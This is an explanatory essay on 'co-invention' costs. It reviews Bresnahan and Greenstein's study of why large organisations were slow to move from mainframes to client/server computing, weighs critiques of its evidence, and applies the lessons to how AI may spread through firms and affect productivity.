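# Co-invention costs: what the spread of client/server computing suggests about AI in firms

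## What is co-invention, and why was the move from mainframes to client/server computing slow?

Co-invention is the inventing that users of a technology do to make it useful to them. It includes new software, new procedures, changed jobs and sometimes new services. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, used the word to distinguish this work from the original invention done by the technology's makers. They studied how large American organisations slowly replaced mainframe computers with networks of smaller machines in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Economists now cite the study when they estimate how fast artificial intelligence will spread through firms.

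### Who invents what

For a payroll system, a computer maker invents the machine and a software company invents the database program that runs on it. Neither knows how a particular employer treats overtime, who must approve a raise, or which benefits follow an employee from one department to another. Someone at the employer has to turn those rules into software, train the clerks, decide who may change a record, and find further uses for the information once it is all in one place. Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, counts all of this as co-invention costs: programming, training, inventing a business purpose for the system, and reorganising to use it well. Users pay these costs before they get any value from the system, and some of the money goes on attempts that fail. The costs also differ a good deal between organisations.

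Bresnahan estimates that buyers of information technology spend roughly three to ten times as much on technical invention as sellers do. The business side of the work (new uses, new organisational structures) costs more than all the technical work by a similar factor. Sellers would therefore account for between 1 and 6 per cent of the total cost of invention.

An earlier, more modest estimate comes from *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994), which reported that organisations behaved as if they could never recover about four fifths of what they spent on a large computer project. Installation and local programming, the obvious irrecoverable items, came to perhaps a third. Bresnahan and Greenstein attributed the gap to changes in business practice, which they judged to cost about as much as the hardware, the purchased software or the programming.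 The share spent on business change is large but uncertain, because the two estimates measure slightly different things.

Most co-invention is small in scale. Bresnahan and his students interviewed managers at 80 large companies. In one typical case, reported by the Stanford University News Service (1996), a Texaco employee responsible for paying electricity bills bought a personal computer and built a database to do the job, replacing a fax machine, a telephone and a clerk. Procter and Gamble, by contrast, built new shipping and inventory systems to meet the delivery terms of retailers such as Wal-Mart. Bresnahan guessed that such ambitious projects returned 30 per cent or more but made up only 5 to 10 per cent of computer use in large organisations.

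Computing is also a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts its users to invent further. The definition comes from *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. One of its cases is the electric motor, which supplied less than 5 per cent of installed horsepower in the United States around 1900 and more than 80 per cent by 1930. A steam engine drove a factory through belts and shafts, so machines had to stand close to the engine. Motors let owners put each machine where the work flowed best. Designing these new layouts was co-invention, and productivity rose because of them as well as the cheaper power.

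Better motors make it more worthwhile to redesign a factory, and redesigned factories make it more worthwhile to improve motors, but different firms do the two kinds of inventing. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if these firms deal with each other only at arm's length, neither takes full account of how much its own efforts benefit the other, and both innovate "too little, too late."

### Two ways to run a payroll

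In mainframe (or host-based) computing, one large central computer, the host, runs most of an organisation's programs. In a payroll department, for example, clerks work at terminals with little or no computing power of their own. The host records new employees' details, applies changes in pay policy and writes the cheques, dividing its processing time among these jobs.

Client/server computing splits the work between a client and a server. The client, the clerk's desktop machine, displays the forms and can check the entries for mistakes. When the clerk finishes, the client sends a request over the network to the server, which holds the personnel database and updates the record. A 1991 article in the archive of EDUCAUSE, an American association for university computing, describes the principle as giving each part of a task to the component that suits it best.

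The division between mainframe and client/server computing is less clear than the names suggest. In a comment published with Bresnahan and Greenstein's paper, the economist Kenneth Flamm doubted that a distinct new technology had arrived around 1989. He argued that computing power had been moving towards end-users for more than twenty years, and that managers of central computer facilities called the trend "client/server" once they could no longer resist it. IBM was even selling some of its large mainframes as servers. Bresnahan and Greenstein concede that the division is a simplification. Flamm's objection makes it harder to date an organisation's switch, but it does not explain why the central facilities resisted for so long.

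Mainframes were good at payroll, and by the late 1980s experienced staff could work out how much capacity they needed for, say, fifty clerks entering changes in the last days of the benefits enrolment period. But people disliked dealing with the system. Clerks had to learn separate commands for each application. Only the computer department could make significant changes. Corrections and new reports waited for months, and a new application took years. A manager who wanted to know which salespeople were behind a fall in regional sales could wait a long time for the answer, and getting it was expensive. Stewart Alsop, who edited a magazine with roots in personal computing and was hardly neutral, complained in early 1994 in *‘Mainframe Renaissance’ Is Really the Revenge of the Non-Techies* that technical staff had held everyone else hostage for two decades. But the computer departments were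 unhappy too, because they took the blame for systems they often could not improve quickly.

Meanwhile, many of the same office workers had personal computers and found them easy to use. Around 1990, technologists expected large organisations to combine the two kinds of machine fairly quickly. Some stressed cost, because microprocessors could now match a mainframe's processing power at a much lower price. But hardware had historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical central facility's budget, which limited the possible savings. Others stressed features. They expected designers to combine the easy-to-use client with the powerful server, assign each the tasks it did best, and get a better system than either alone.

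Some people even hoped that client/server would make co-invention easier. Business people already built their own spreadsheets, so perhaps they could also write their own applications using company data. If they couldn't, programmers could build what they guessed users wanted and keep revising it in response to complaints, much faster than on a mainframe.

An employer that tried to move its payroll to client/server in 1990 faced several problems. Clients, servers and networks came from different makers and differed in many technical details. Few suppliers yet sold the programming tools. The employer's own programmers knew mainframes, and people who knew the new systems cost more. The payroll records and programs were on the mainframe, as were other programs that needed to use them. Because a payroll failure is serious, a careful employer would run the old and new systems side by side until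 it trusted the new one, which could mean paying for duplicate equipment and software for many months. Tools, standards and skills improved in the early 1990s, but by the middle of the decade client/server was still worse than the mainframe in some respects, though better in others.

### Sales fell before users moved

The mainframe makers suffered almost at once. Time's *How IBM Was Left Behind* (December 1992) reported that the mainframe market had regularly grown 15 per cent a year, but that growth had slowed to 4 per cent since 1990. IBM's mainframe business, which produced about 60 per cent of its profits, shrank by 10 per cent in 1992. Wang Laboratories, another maker of large systems, filed for bankruptcy that August. The Roanoke Times' *IBM Loses $5.5 Billion* (1993) put IBM's loss for 1992 at a record $4.97 billion and its share price at about $48, down from above $100 in the summer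 of 1992. Mainframes were not IBM's only problem, and it would have made a profit of $1.42 billion without the cost of restructuring, so its share price is a better guide than its loss to what investors expected of mainframes.

Users, however, had barely begun to convert. Total mainframe capacity in corporate data centres kept growing through 1994, though more slowly than before. Bresnahan and Greenstein had explained in 1994 how sales could collapse before users converted. They found that the share of mainframe sites making a lasting addition to their processing power fell from 33 per cent in 1984–86 to 25 per cent in 1989–91. After allowing for the recession, they estimated that sites nationwide had undertaken over 1,400 fewer mainframe projects than expected. Buyers had not shifted these projects to client/server systems, because very few organisations moved working applications to them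 before 1993. They were waiting for the new technology to mature, and the orders they postponed reduced current sales as much as orders lost to a competitor would have.

According to a 1994 article in EDUCAUSE's archive, IBM's managers seem not to have believed that customers could manage the reprogramming. The reprogramming was hard, but the difficulty did not protect IBM's sales as they had expected. Alsop made the opposite mistake when he predicted in 1991 that the last mainframe would be unplugged on 15 March 1996. He admitted his error in 2002, and the Computer History Museum's *What Became of Mainframes?* describes the machines as the backbone of world banking.

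### Seven explanations for the delay

Bresnahan and Greenstein compared seven explanations for the slow move. Their unit of study was the establishment, usually the data-processing centre of a large organisation. Under each explanation, different establishments would switch first and last.

| Explanation | First to switch | Last to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Best of both worlds | Complex establishments | Simple establishments |
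| Establishment size | Small establishments | Large establishments |
| Vendor lock-in | Those with few ties to a mainframe maker | Those that depend on the maker's own products |
| Market thickness | Users of widely sold software | Users of niche software |
| Self-interested computer departments | Those with weak departments | Those with powerful departments |
| Idiosyncratic applications | Those that buy standard software | Those that had to write their own |
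| Co-invention | Simple establishments | Complex establishments |

The best-of-both-worlds theory, popular in the trade press, held that establishments with complex systems stood to gain most from easier-to-use machines and quicker development, because they had the worst relations with their computer departments and the most unwieldy process for developing software. The size explanation is based on the history of minicomputers, which had competed with mainframes at small establishments but not much at large ones. If client/server was another small-computer technology, it would spread from establishments with few employees to those with many as manufacturers built bigger servers.

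Vendor lock-in is the familiar complaint about IBM. An employer whose payroll relies on IBM's database and networking software has to replace both to leave. This dependence may be a technical accident or the result of a sales policy that steers customers towards proprietary products. Either way, the employers that depend most on IBM should try client/server computing later than others and also take longest to complete the move.

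Market thickness is a more benign explanation for the same ties. Software is expensive to write but cheap to copy, so suppliers write first for the largest groups of customers. The many establishments that used IBM's own programs could expect replacements early, whereas users of an obscure payroll package might wait for years. Establishments that run mostly the vendor's software should therefore be the slowest to move if lock-in is the explanation, but fairly mobile if market thickness is.

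The computer department was also suspected of delaying the move. Its staff had skills that were worth most on the old system, and they knew more about the technology than the managers above them, so they had both a motive and an opportunity to stall. A more charitable interpretation is that the department had, for example, written its own payroll program because nothing on the market fitted the employer's unusual rules, and rewriting it took time. Both interpretations predict delay at establishments with a lot of software written in-house, especially where the systems are complex, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside.

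On the co-invention theory, the delay comes from fitting the organisation and the new system to each other. A complex establishment has built jobs, procedures and sometimes its dealings with suppliers and customers around the mainframe. Its staff have to redesign these one by one to get the benefits of client/server and avoid its weaknesses. They hesitate to start because they remember what the last such effort took, and they finish late because there is so much work.

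Several of these explanations could be true at once, but the "best of both worlds" and co-invention explanations lead to opposite predictions from the same facts. Bresnahan and Greenstein showed the contrast in 1994 with two curves. Let B(x) be the benefit of switching for an establishment of complexity x, and C(x) the cost. Both rise with x, and the net benefit of switching is B(x) − C(x). The most complex establishments therefore switch first if benefits rise faster than costs, and last if costs rise faster.

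Suppose a simple establishment would gain 10 from moving its payroll to client/server at a cost of 5, and a complex one would gain 30. If the move costs the complex establishment 15, its net gain is 15, compared with 5 for the simple one, so it has the stronger reason to go first. If the move costs it 28, its net gain is only 2, even though its gross gain is still three times as large as the simple one's.

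Choosing between the seven explanations requires tracking individual establishments year by year to see which ones move to client/server. Total sales aren't enough, since all seven are compatible with a slow start. Users' complaints aren't enough either. Long waits and unhappy managers may mean that an establishment badly needs a new system, or that changing any system there is unusually hard, which would explain the long waits.

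## What did Bresnahan and Greenstein find, and how strong is their evidence?

Bresnahan and Greenstein found that the establishments with the most complex computing were the slowest to start moving to client/server systems. The co-invention explanation predicts this, but the trade press had expected the opposite. The data came from a market research firm that had collected them for other purposes, so Bresnahan and Greenstein had to infer how complex each establishment's computing was and when it switched. Most doubts about the study concern those two inferences.

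### The establishments and the measures

Computer Intelligence Infocorp surveyed about 70 per cent of large computer users each year and designed its database for companies selling software and equipment. Bresnahan and Greenstein used its records to follow 12,545 establishments that had a mainframe in 1989 and had listed their software, tracking them to the end of 1994. The sample covers close to 60 per cent of large-system users in the United States, and almost nine in ten Fortune 500 companies had at least one establishment in it.

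Each manager listed the programs they considered most important, usually about thirty. Bresnahan and Greenstein sorted the 1989 lists by purpose and used the share of programs in each category as a proxy for complexity. Scientific computing, such as weather simulation, was at the simple end because it needs speed but few people's jobs depend on how the system is arranged. Online transaction processing, which handles seat reservations and cash machines, was at the complex end because customers are waiting and a failure stops the business. Establishments that did this listed a lot of communications software and database tools. Bresnahan and Greenstein also calculated the share of programs written by an establishment's own staff. A third of establishments listed no such programs.

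Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred each establishment's switch to client/server computing from its hardware. An establishment "started" in the first year that the capacity of its smaller machines exceeded its December 1988 level, and "finished" when it had no mainframe left. The broad definition of a server included every minicomputer and workstation that the computer department controlled. The narrow definition generally required a machine to run at least five categories of software, which excluded, for instance, a workstation that did a single job for one engineer.

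By the end of 1994, 7,515 establishments (60 per cent) had started switching to client/server computing under the broad definition, and 5,316 (42 per cent) under the narrow one. Only 1,857 (15 per cent) had finished. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because 2,549 establishments closed, moved their computing elsewhere or stopped answering the survey, and any that left before switching count as not having switched. The most common arrangement in 1994 was a mixture of mainframes and servers. Establishments tended to put new applications on servers and avoid an expensive expansion of the mainframe, but few gradually reduced their mainframe capacity.

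Flamm doubted that client/server was a distinct new technology, and the dates of the starts give his doubt considerable weight. On the broad definition, a third of starts (2,490) happened in 1989, yet Bresnahan and Greenstein had themselves reported in 1994 that very few organisations moved working applications before 1993. Many of the early starts were probably part of the long spread of small machines that Flamm described. He noted that IBM's AS/400, which the study classes as a server, was selling well before 1989. The narrow definition reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a quarter of its starts also fall in 1989.

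Flamm also pointed out that a company could give up its mainframe by paying another firm to run its programs on one elsewhere. If the company's own data centre stayed in the survey with a few small machines, the centre would appear to have moved entirely to client/server. Nobody knows how many of the 1,857 finishes were of this kind.

### One estimate, worked through

Bresnahan and Greenstein used duration models, which estimate how long it takes for an event to happen, to relate the software an establishment had in 1989 to how quickly it switched to client/server. These models can use incomplete histories. If an establishment left the survey after 1991 without having bought a server, the models still use the fact that it waited beyond 1991. Bresnahan and Greenstein chose the Weibull model, which lets the chance of switching, among establishments that have not yet switched, rise or fall smoothly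 over time. They found that this chance rose over the period.

Take an establishment where database tools make up 23 per cent of the listed programs and communications software 31 per cent, a common combination and a complex one. Let T be the expected time until it gets its first server. On the broad definition, the derivative of log T with respect to the share of software written in-house is 0.59. Suppose that share is higher by 0.25, roughly one standard deviation, so that it is 35 per cent, say, and not 10 per cent. The expected time is then multiplied by

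exp(0.59 × 0.25) ≈ 1.16.

On the narrow definition the derivative is 0.39, and the same calculation gives about 1.10. Bresnahan and Greenstein summarise the delay as 10 to 15 per cent. For an establishment that would otherwise have waited four years, that is five to eight months.

In a simple setting, with no database tools or communications software listed, the derivative is only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.13. The same increase in in-house software would delay the start by less than 3 per cent, and the true effect could easily be zero. In-house software slowed the start only where the rest of the system was also complex.

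They did not delay the finish, even in complex settings, and they did not make an establishment that had begun to buy servers more likely to enlarge its mainframe capacity. Bresnahan and Greenstein used this contrast to separate the two explanations that concern the computer department. Staff protecting their own position should have resisted to the end, whereas staff who had to work out how to rewrite unusual programs would be slow to begin but could proceed at a normal pace once they had learned how. The results fit the second explanation better, and Bresnahan and Greenstein say they prefer it "weakly".

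The caution is justified because 85 per cent of establishments had not yet finished, which leaves the estimates for finishing too imprecise to rule out a moderate delay. Some departments may also have resisted at first before senior managers overruled them. The evidence counts against the idea that departments were powerful enough to block the change permanently, but few people who had studied them believed that.

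### Who moved first

Scientific users were the fastest to adopt a first server. Where a quarter of the listed programs were scientific, the expected time to adoption was about 13 per cent shorter than where that quarter was basic system software. Establishments that had written many of their own programs with database and communications tools were the slowest, with a gap of more than 25 per cent between them and the scientific users. The estimates of the time to finish the move to client/server show the same order but are less precise.

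This is the main evidence for co-invention and against the best-of-both-worlds explanation. However, establishments with a lot of standard business software, such as accounting packages, also started late, which fits the co-invention explanation less well. Bresnahan and Greenstein had expected generic packages to require less co-invention than custom-built systems.

Differences between industries followed a similar pattern. About 20 per cent of establishments were in a vanguard of mostly engineering-based industries, including oil and gas, chemicals, computers and instruments. Around 45 per cent were in a rearguard of banks, insurers, state and local governments and other organisations that mainly handle information. The remaining 35 per cent were in between. Bresnahan and Greenstein had assumed that industries would differ in both the benefits and the costs of switching, and were surprised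 that differences in cost seemed to explain most of the extremes.

The size explanation found little support. Neither the number of mainframes beyond the first nor their power appreciably affected when establishments started moving to client/server. Establishments with a single mainframe started later under one definition but not the other. Unlike minicomputers, client/server systems attracted establishments of every size.

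Flamm accepted that there was an order of adoption but questioned whether a large share of communications software shows that an establishment is complex, and whether engineers moved before bankers because their adjustment costs were lower. Without data on complexity or adjustment costs, he asked, "how is one to judge?" Bresnahan and Greenstein had interviewed users and found that the interviews supported their reading of the software lists. But they had no figures for co-invention costs such as retraining, redesigned jobs or failed projects, and inferred these costs from who adopted late.

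Users may move early because of large benefits as well as low costs. Scientific users cared most about calculating speed, which workstations supplied cheaply, and many had left the mainframe in the 1970s and 1980s. They may have gone first because workstations gave them exactly what they wanted. Part of their lead could also come from the way the study defines a server. They were the users most likely to buy workstations for ordinary technical work, and even the narrow definition was more lenient towards them, because it let engineering and graphics programs count towards the required mix of software.

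Bresnahan and Greenstein recognised this difficulty in their 1994 study, writing that their results "could be turned around by appropriate coincidence theories." Large, complex sites may have had the most reason to wait for future standards and software because they would benefit most from them. The study does offer some supporting evidence from mainframe purchases. Between the mid-1980s and 1989–91, scientific sites cut back their purchases more than others, apparently to wait for the new technology, while sites that ran large database and communications applications on powerful machines cut back less. But the two studies share their main weakness because they used data from the same survey and much the same proxies.

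The slow start of late adopters such as banks and insurers is harder to explain without co-invention costs. These firms depended heavily on their computer systems and had long complained about them, so they should have been among the first to switch if the benefits of client/server had decided the order. Anyone who rejects the co-invention explanation has to argue either that these firms had little to gain, which few people believed at the time, or that they gained unusually much by waiting. The second argument is close to the co-invention explanation, since waiting for better tools is valuable to such users largely because fitting a new system to their organisation is hard.

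### Ties to suppliers

To test vendor lock-in and market thickness, Bresnahan and Greenstein looked at who wrote the software that establishments obtained from outside. About half of it came from the maker of the mainframe. More than a third came from independent ("third-party") companies whose programs ran on only one type of mainframe. Most of the rest came from consultants or companies that sold versions for several incompatible mainframes.

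Users of the multi-platform programs were the first to start moving to client/server. The slowest to start had a lot of the mainframe maker's own software, but which kind depends on whether the broad or narrow definition is used. Among the rest, the order of starting did not match how closely they were tied to the mainframe maker. This gives some support for lock-in, but that support nearly disappears because the mainframe maker's customers were not noticeably slow to finish the move. Close ties seem to have made them cautious about starting but not to have locked them in.

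Third-party software tied to one platform had the strongest effect on finishing. Bresnahan and Greenstein attribute this to market thickness. Mainframe makers had large markets and found it worthwhile to rewrite their products for the new systems, as IBM did with its key software. Small companies with specialised programs often didn't find it worthwhile, so their customers had to keep the old machine. This explanation is plausible, but the study has no measure of the size of each program's market, and the category's biggest supplier by far was Computer Associates, one of the major software firms of the day rather than a small company.

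Bresnahan and Greenstein also argued that antitrust policy towards close ties between buyers and sellers of computers was too interventionist. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested whether such ties delayed the switch, not whether sellers could charge high prices in the meantime. Their own 1994 study concluded that most mainframe makers kept their monopoly over the customers who stayed, even as the number of those customers fell.

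### Prices, waiting and whether the switch got easier

The study contains no price data. David Brownstone, the other economist whose comment appeared with the paper, suspected that client/server hardware and software were becoming cheaper relative to mainframes, which would have led users to switch faster over time even if co-invention had cost nothing. Flamm was also worried by a simple regression in an earlier version of the paper. It related computing capacity to the same variables plus an indicator for each year, and only the year indicators explained much. Something that changed over time was clearly important, and prices were an obvious candidate.

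Bresnahan and Greenstein replied in the paper that hardware was a small part of the total cost. The larger changes were in software reliability, the stability of standards and the supply of programmers, and nobody had a good price index for those. Five years was also too short to estimate the effect of economy-wide changes. Their model allowed for these changes indirectly, by letting client/server become more attractive over time.

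The reply holds for comparisons between establishments. A fall in price that everyone shares can explain why more of them switched in 1994 than in 1991, but not why banks switched after chemical companies, unless cheap hardware was worth more to the chemical companies. The reply is less useful for explaining the overall pace. The switch might have been even slower if prices had stopped falling in 1990, and the study cannot show by how much.

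The choice of statistical model is a smaller worry. Bresnahan and Greenstein tried several alternatives to the Weibull and got much the same results. Brownstone suggested letting the rise in the chance of switching differ between types of establishment, but doubted this would change the conclusions.

Bresnahan and Greenstein also claimed that the switch became easier during the period. They called a switch "easy" if server capacity rose and mainframe capacity fell in the same year, and "hard" if the mainframe reduction came a year later, which suggests that the establishment ran both systems side by side. Hard switches, they wrote, became rarer relative to easy ones. Their own raw counts point the other way:

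| Period | Easy | Hard | Hard as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–90 | 273 | 84 | 24% |
| 1989–91 | 402 | 133 | 25% |
| 1990–92 | 224 | 122 | 35% |
| 1991–93 | 171 | 186 | 52% |
| 1992–94 | 167 | 165 | 50% |

The claim comes from a statistical model that compares years while holding the establishments' characteristics constant, so the two results could in principle both be right. If the simple establishments switched first, later switches would be harder on average even while switching became easier for any given establishment. But Bresnahan and Greenstein report that most of the characteristics they measured did not predict how hard a switch would be, so holding them constant should make little difference, and certainly should not turn a doubling into a decline. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy, and the claim is not safe to rely on without an explanation.

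Brownstone accepted the claim and inferred that users had good reason to put off the switch if they could see that consultants and better software were on the way. He found the case for co-invention costs "compelling" but saw no evidence of a market failure. Rewriting programs and retraining staff use up real resources, and an employer that waits because of these costs may be making the right decision.

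Bresnahan and Greenstein agreed that nobody was to blame for the delay, but they thought it caused a wider loss. When the users with most to gain adopt a technology first, others can copy what they learn. The first to adopt client/server computing were laboratories and engineering firms, whose experience was of limited use to an insurance company with thousands of policies to administer. This loss could be a market failure, because no single employer has a reason to take it into account. However, Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred it from the order of adoption and did not observe whether establishments learned from one another. They also did not measure output or productivity, so their data cannot show whether an employer lost anything by switching a year later, or how much.

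## How does the finding become an argument about AI?

The 1996 data compare one establishment with another, so they show which ones moved late. The argument about AI also depends on the claim that, over time, users' inventing generally lags behind that of a technology's makers. Bresnahan and Greenstein made that claim in their conclusion and gave two reasons for it. They did not test either reason with their data, so most of the support has to come from later studies of the internet, hospital records and firms' spending on information technology.

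### Why users fall behind

One reason is that a manager redesigning an insurer's claims department has much less knowledge to draw on than an engineer designing a new processor. The engineer's science is general and cumulative, so a result from one laboratory holds in another and each design builds on the last. Bresnahan and Greenstein pointed out that Harvard Business School was less than a century old, and that efforts to analyse organisations scientifically were far more recent. Yet they thought the manager's problem was just as hard as the engineer's.

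The other reason is that a better way of using technology is harder to copy than the technology itself. A company that has designed a chip or written a database program can sell it millions of times and reuse parts of it in the next version. An insurer that finds a better way to handle claims mostly uses it in its own offices. Other insurers may hear about it at a users' group and imitate it, but each has to fit it to its own policies, staff and records.

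Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred that late adopters of client/server computing gained little by borrowing from early adopters, because the early adopters were engineers. If AI spreads in the same order, its early users will also have few useful lessons for the firms that need them most.

Carol Corrado, an economist at the business research group the Conference Board, described an AI version of the copying problem at an August 2024 panel (transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She said a firm can copy a competitor's AI technology almost for free, but it can't copy the competitor's private data and has to collect its own. She expected ideas to spread very fast where the data are public, as when Lyft imitated Uber. Her point applies best to systems that firms train on their own records. A firm that rents a general language model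 doesn't need data to train it, but for many uses it still has to connect the model to its records.

### Tests on the internet and hospital records

Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2005) studied which of 86,879 American business establishments had adopted various uses of the internet by 2000. Their main question was whether city or rural establishments were ahead. If co-invention costs matter, cities should lead in the difficult uses, because firms there can more easily find people with the right skills. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, summarise the results and reinterpret them:

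| Purpose | Basic use | Advanced use |
|---|---|---|
| Communication within the establishment | Internal web pages: no consistent difference | Software that manages resources or customer relations: more common in big cities |
| Communication with other establishments | Email and web browsing: more common in less populated areas | Online transactions: no consistent difference |

Compared with basic uses that serve roughly the same purpose, advanced uses are adopted relatively more in cities, which is the effect of co-invention costs. Adoption shifts towards smaller places when the technology is used for external rather than internal communication of roughly the same difficulty, because reaching distant firms cheaply is worth more there. These comparisons partly separate costs from benefits, which the 1996 study could not do for its scientific users. But Forman and colleagues still inferred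 the costs, this time from location.

A 2008 paper using the same data found that large firms tended to adopt advanced internet technology early, and argued that these firms had more resources for co-invention. But size had made little difference to early adoption of client/server computing, so it is not a reliable guide to which firms will find a new technology hard to use.

Dranove and colleagues (2014) studied what hospitals gained from electronic medical records. Agrawal and colleagues report their finding that large hospitals and those in cities with many health information technology workers were more likely to reduce their costs, but only after several years. Many adopters failed. Hospitals without a large local pool of these workers had substantially higher costs even six years after adoption, with little benefit. This evidence is stronger than the 1996 study's because it covers results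 as well as purchases. It also suggests that a hospital without the people to do the co-invention will not gain simply by waiting.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) found a similar delay in data on firms from many industries. Measured productivity fell in the first years after firms invested in information technology and eventually rose, in a J-shaped curve. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, the evidence suggests that investment in intangible assets caused the fall. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) lists redesigned processes, training, software and business models among these assets. They take time and money to build but produce no immediate output that statisticians can count.

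Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces one unit of output a year. It moves 10 of them from production to redesigning its processes for two years. Let Q be everything the firm produces, including the redesign, let I be the redesign work that the statistics leave out, and let L be the number of workers. Measured productivity is

(Q − I) / L = (100 − 10) / 100 = 0.90.

Suppose also that the redesign succeeds, the 10 workers return to production, and everyone then produces 5 per cent more than before.

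| Period | Workers in production | Measured output | Uncounted redesign work | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 90 | 10 a year | 0.90 |
| Year 3 onwards | 100 | 105 | 0 | 1.05 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the first year, although the firm is building an asset and its employees are working as much as before. In the third year it rises by nearly 17 per cent, which is just as misleading, because most of the rise comes from moving the 10 workers back. The firm has given up 20 units of output to gain 5 a year, so it doesn't make up the lost output until the end of the sixth year.

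If the redesign had failed, the figures for the first two years would have been the same. A fall in productivity after a firm buys AI is therefore not evidence that a rise will follow. At the hospitals without local expertise, productivity seems to have fallen without rising later.

Firms' own accounts are not much help either. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Shane Greenstein on Co-Invention and the Geography of AI Innovation*, a podcast interview, Greenstein said that co-invention rarely counts as formal research and is often "buried under operations". (The transcript gives the date as Wednesday 5 November 2024, but that date fell on a Wednesday in 2025, and Greenstein discusses papers from 2025.)

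### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument about AI runs as follows:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, so most of its value to firms depends on what they invent in order to use it.
2. This co-invention is expensive, especially where the work is bound up with a firm's own procedures and many people's jobs.
3. Knowledge of how to reorganise firms accumulates slowly, and each firm has to adapt a good idea anew, so co-invention advances more slowly than AI does.
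4. Firms therefore begin with uses that require little change and postpone the others.
5. The largest productivity gains come from uses that require a lot of change, and firms pay for the change before they benefit.
6. AI will therefore spread through firms, and raise their productivity, more slowly than AI itself improves.

The conclusion combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others. *Slow adoption* means that many firms start using AI late. *Shallow use* means that firms fit AI into their existing jobs and procedures. *Delayed productivity* means that the gains come, or show up in the statistics, years after adoption. For example, a firm could give every employee an AI system within a week without changing jobs or procedures, and a firm that reorganised at once could still report lower productivity for two years. The 1996 study is evidence about adoption, while the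 hospital study and the J-curve are mainly evidence about delay.

On the first premise, Baily and Kane (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, is a general-purpose technology. They also find signs that it makes research and development more efficient, and for both reasons they expect faster productivity growth. *Generative AI at the crossroads*, a Brookings working paper, reaches the same two findings and adds that firms have historically taken a long time to integrate revolutionary technologies. The premise also includes the need for co-invention. Bresnahan and Yin write in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today* that such technologies "permit, but do not direct, the invention of applications."

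The 1996 study can't show whether large established firms face higher adjustment costs than adaptable new ones, because its sample left out new establishments that had never owned a mainframe. McElheran (2025) cites it, among other work, for the view that they do. That view may still be true.

### Why the early successes were narrow

Bresnahan is the main proponent of the claim about shallow use. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) describes two large commercial uses of AI: user interfaces and matching consumers with products. These already brought in hundreds of billions of dollars, but in a narrow range of industries. He saw no good reason to expect AI to affect the demand for labour differently from earlier information technology, which had slowly changed whole systems of production.

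Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, argues that the early uses of AI succeeded where firms did not need a digital transformation, meaning a reorganisation of the business around digital data and software. He sees such a transformation as a key step on every path to wider use. At the Technology Policy Institute panel, he noted that the most successful users, such as Alphabet and Meta, had been almost purely digital before they adopted AI.

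He also pointed out that AI makes statistical errors. These matter little when Amazon chooses four products to show a customer, since the customer can ignore a bad suggestion. In most other businesses, someone has to invent a procedure that limits the harm an error can do. Corrado gave the example of factories where software advised workers to adjust a dial. Companies compared the advice with the workers' decisions for years before they trusted the software to turn the dial itself. Bresnahan said that handing decisions over to machines in this way would take "decades" across the economy, but he did not apply that estimate to every use of AI.

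His forecast also depended on how easy AI became to use. Graphical interfaces let many more people use computer systems in the 1990s, and he thought generative AI might do the same for data-intensive applications. Software companies were also building generative AI into products that ordinary firms already bought. If these changes made AI easy enough to use, he said, they would solve the problem of narrow use "in a good way".

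### Small improvements and rare successes

Wide adoption of a technology may still produce little value. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025), in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, distinguish incremental co-invention, which adds a technology cheaply to an existing business, from novel co-invention, which creates a new product or service at high cost and with an uncertain outcome. Putting a radio station's broadcasts online was incremental. Netflix's move from mailing DVDs to streaming was novel, and the company took more than seven years to find a reliable process.

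Greenstein's Digitopoly column *Private Returns on Technology Adoption* (2025) describes a test of the distinction. If every firm in an industry makes similar small improvements, each firm's online success should be proportional to the business it already had. Among more than 2,000 radio stations, those with more listeners in 1993 did have larger online audiences in 2013. About 100 newspapers fitted the prediction less well, because the larger ones gained more than a proportional share.

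The three economists then classified 2,400 leading websites and smartphone apps from 2013. Incremental co-invention accounted for about 6 per cent of their value. Its share would still be less than 18 per cent if it accounted for all the value in smaller firms outside the data. Retail trade and four media and entertainment industries produced 97 per cent of the value from novel co-invention. Healthcare and most of manufacturing were absent.

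If AI follows this pattern, the number of firms using it will be a poor measure of how much they gain. However, the estimates are of private value, not productivity, and some of what a company earns from advertising may be revenue that its competitors lose. The results also show that the argument about delay is incomplete, because some successful novel co-inventions, such as Snapchat, came from new firms that had no old system to convert. If new firms produce most of the value from AI, slow reorganisation at established ones will hold back the economy less.

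### Benefits and disagreements

Agrawal and colleagues accept that co-invention costs matter but object that economists have neglected benefits. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, so how soon a firm adopts it should also depend on what better predictions are worth to that firm. The benefits also determine what kind of co-invention the firm needs. Predictions are useful for making decisions, and most organisations divide decisions among people with different interests.

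Their example is a hospital emergency department. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) used data on 246,265 emergency visits to build an algorithm that predicted heart attacks substantially better than doctors did. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test, which costs about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, a more invasive and definitive procedure that costs about $28,000. Agrawal and colleagues assigned illustrative payoffs to the doctor and the hospital's administrators, and worked out what each would prefer:

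| Predicted chance of a heart attack | Doctor prefers | Administrators prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send patient home | Send patient home |
| 15% | Stress test | Stress test |
| 50% | Stress test | Catheterisation |
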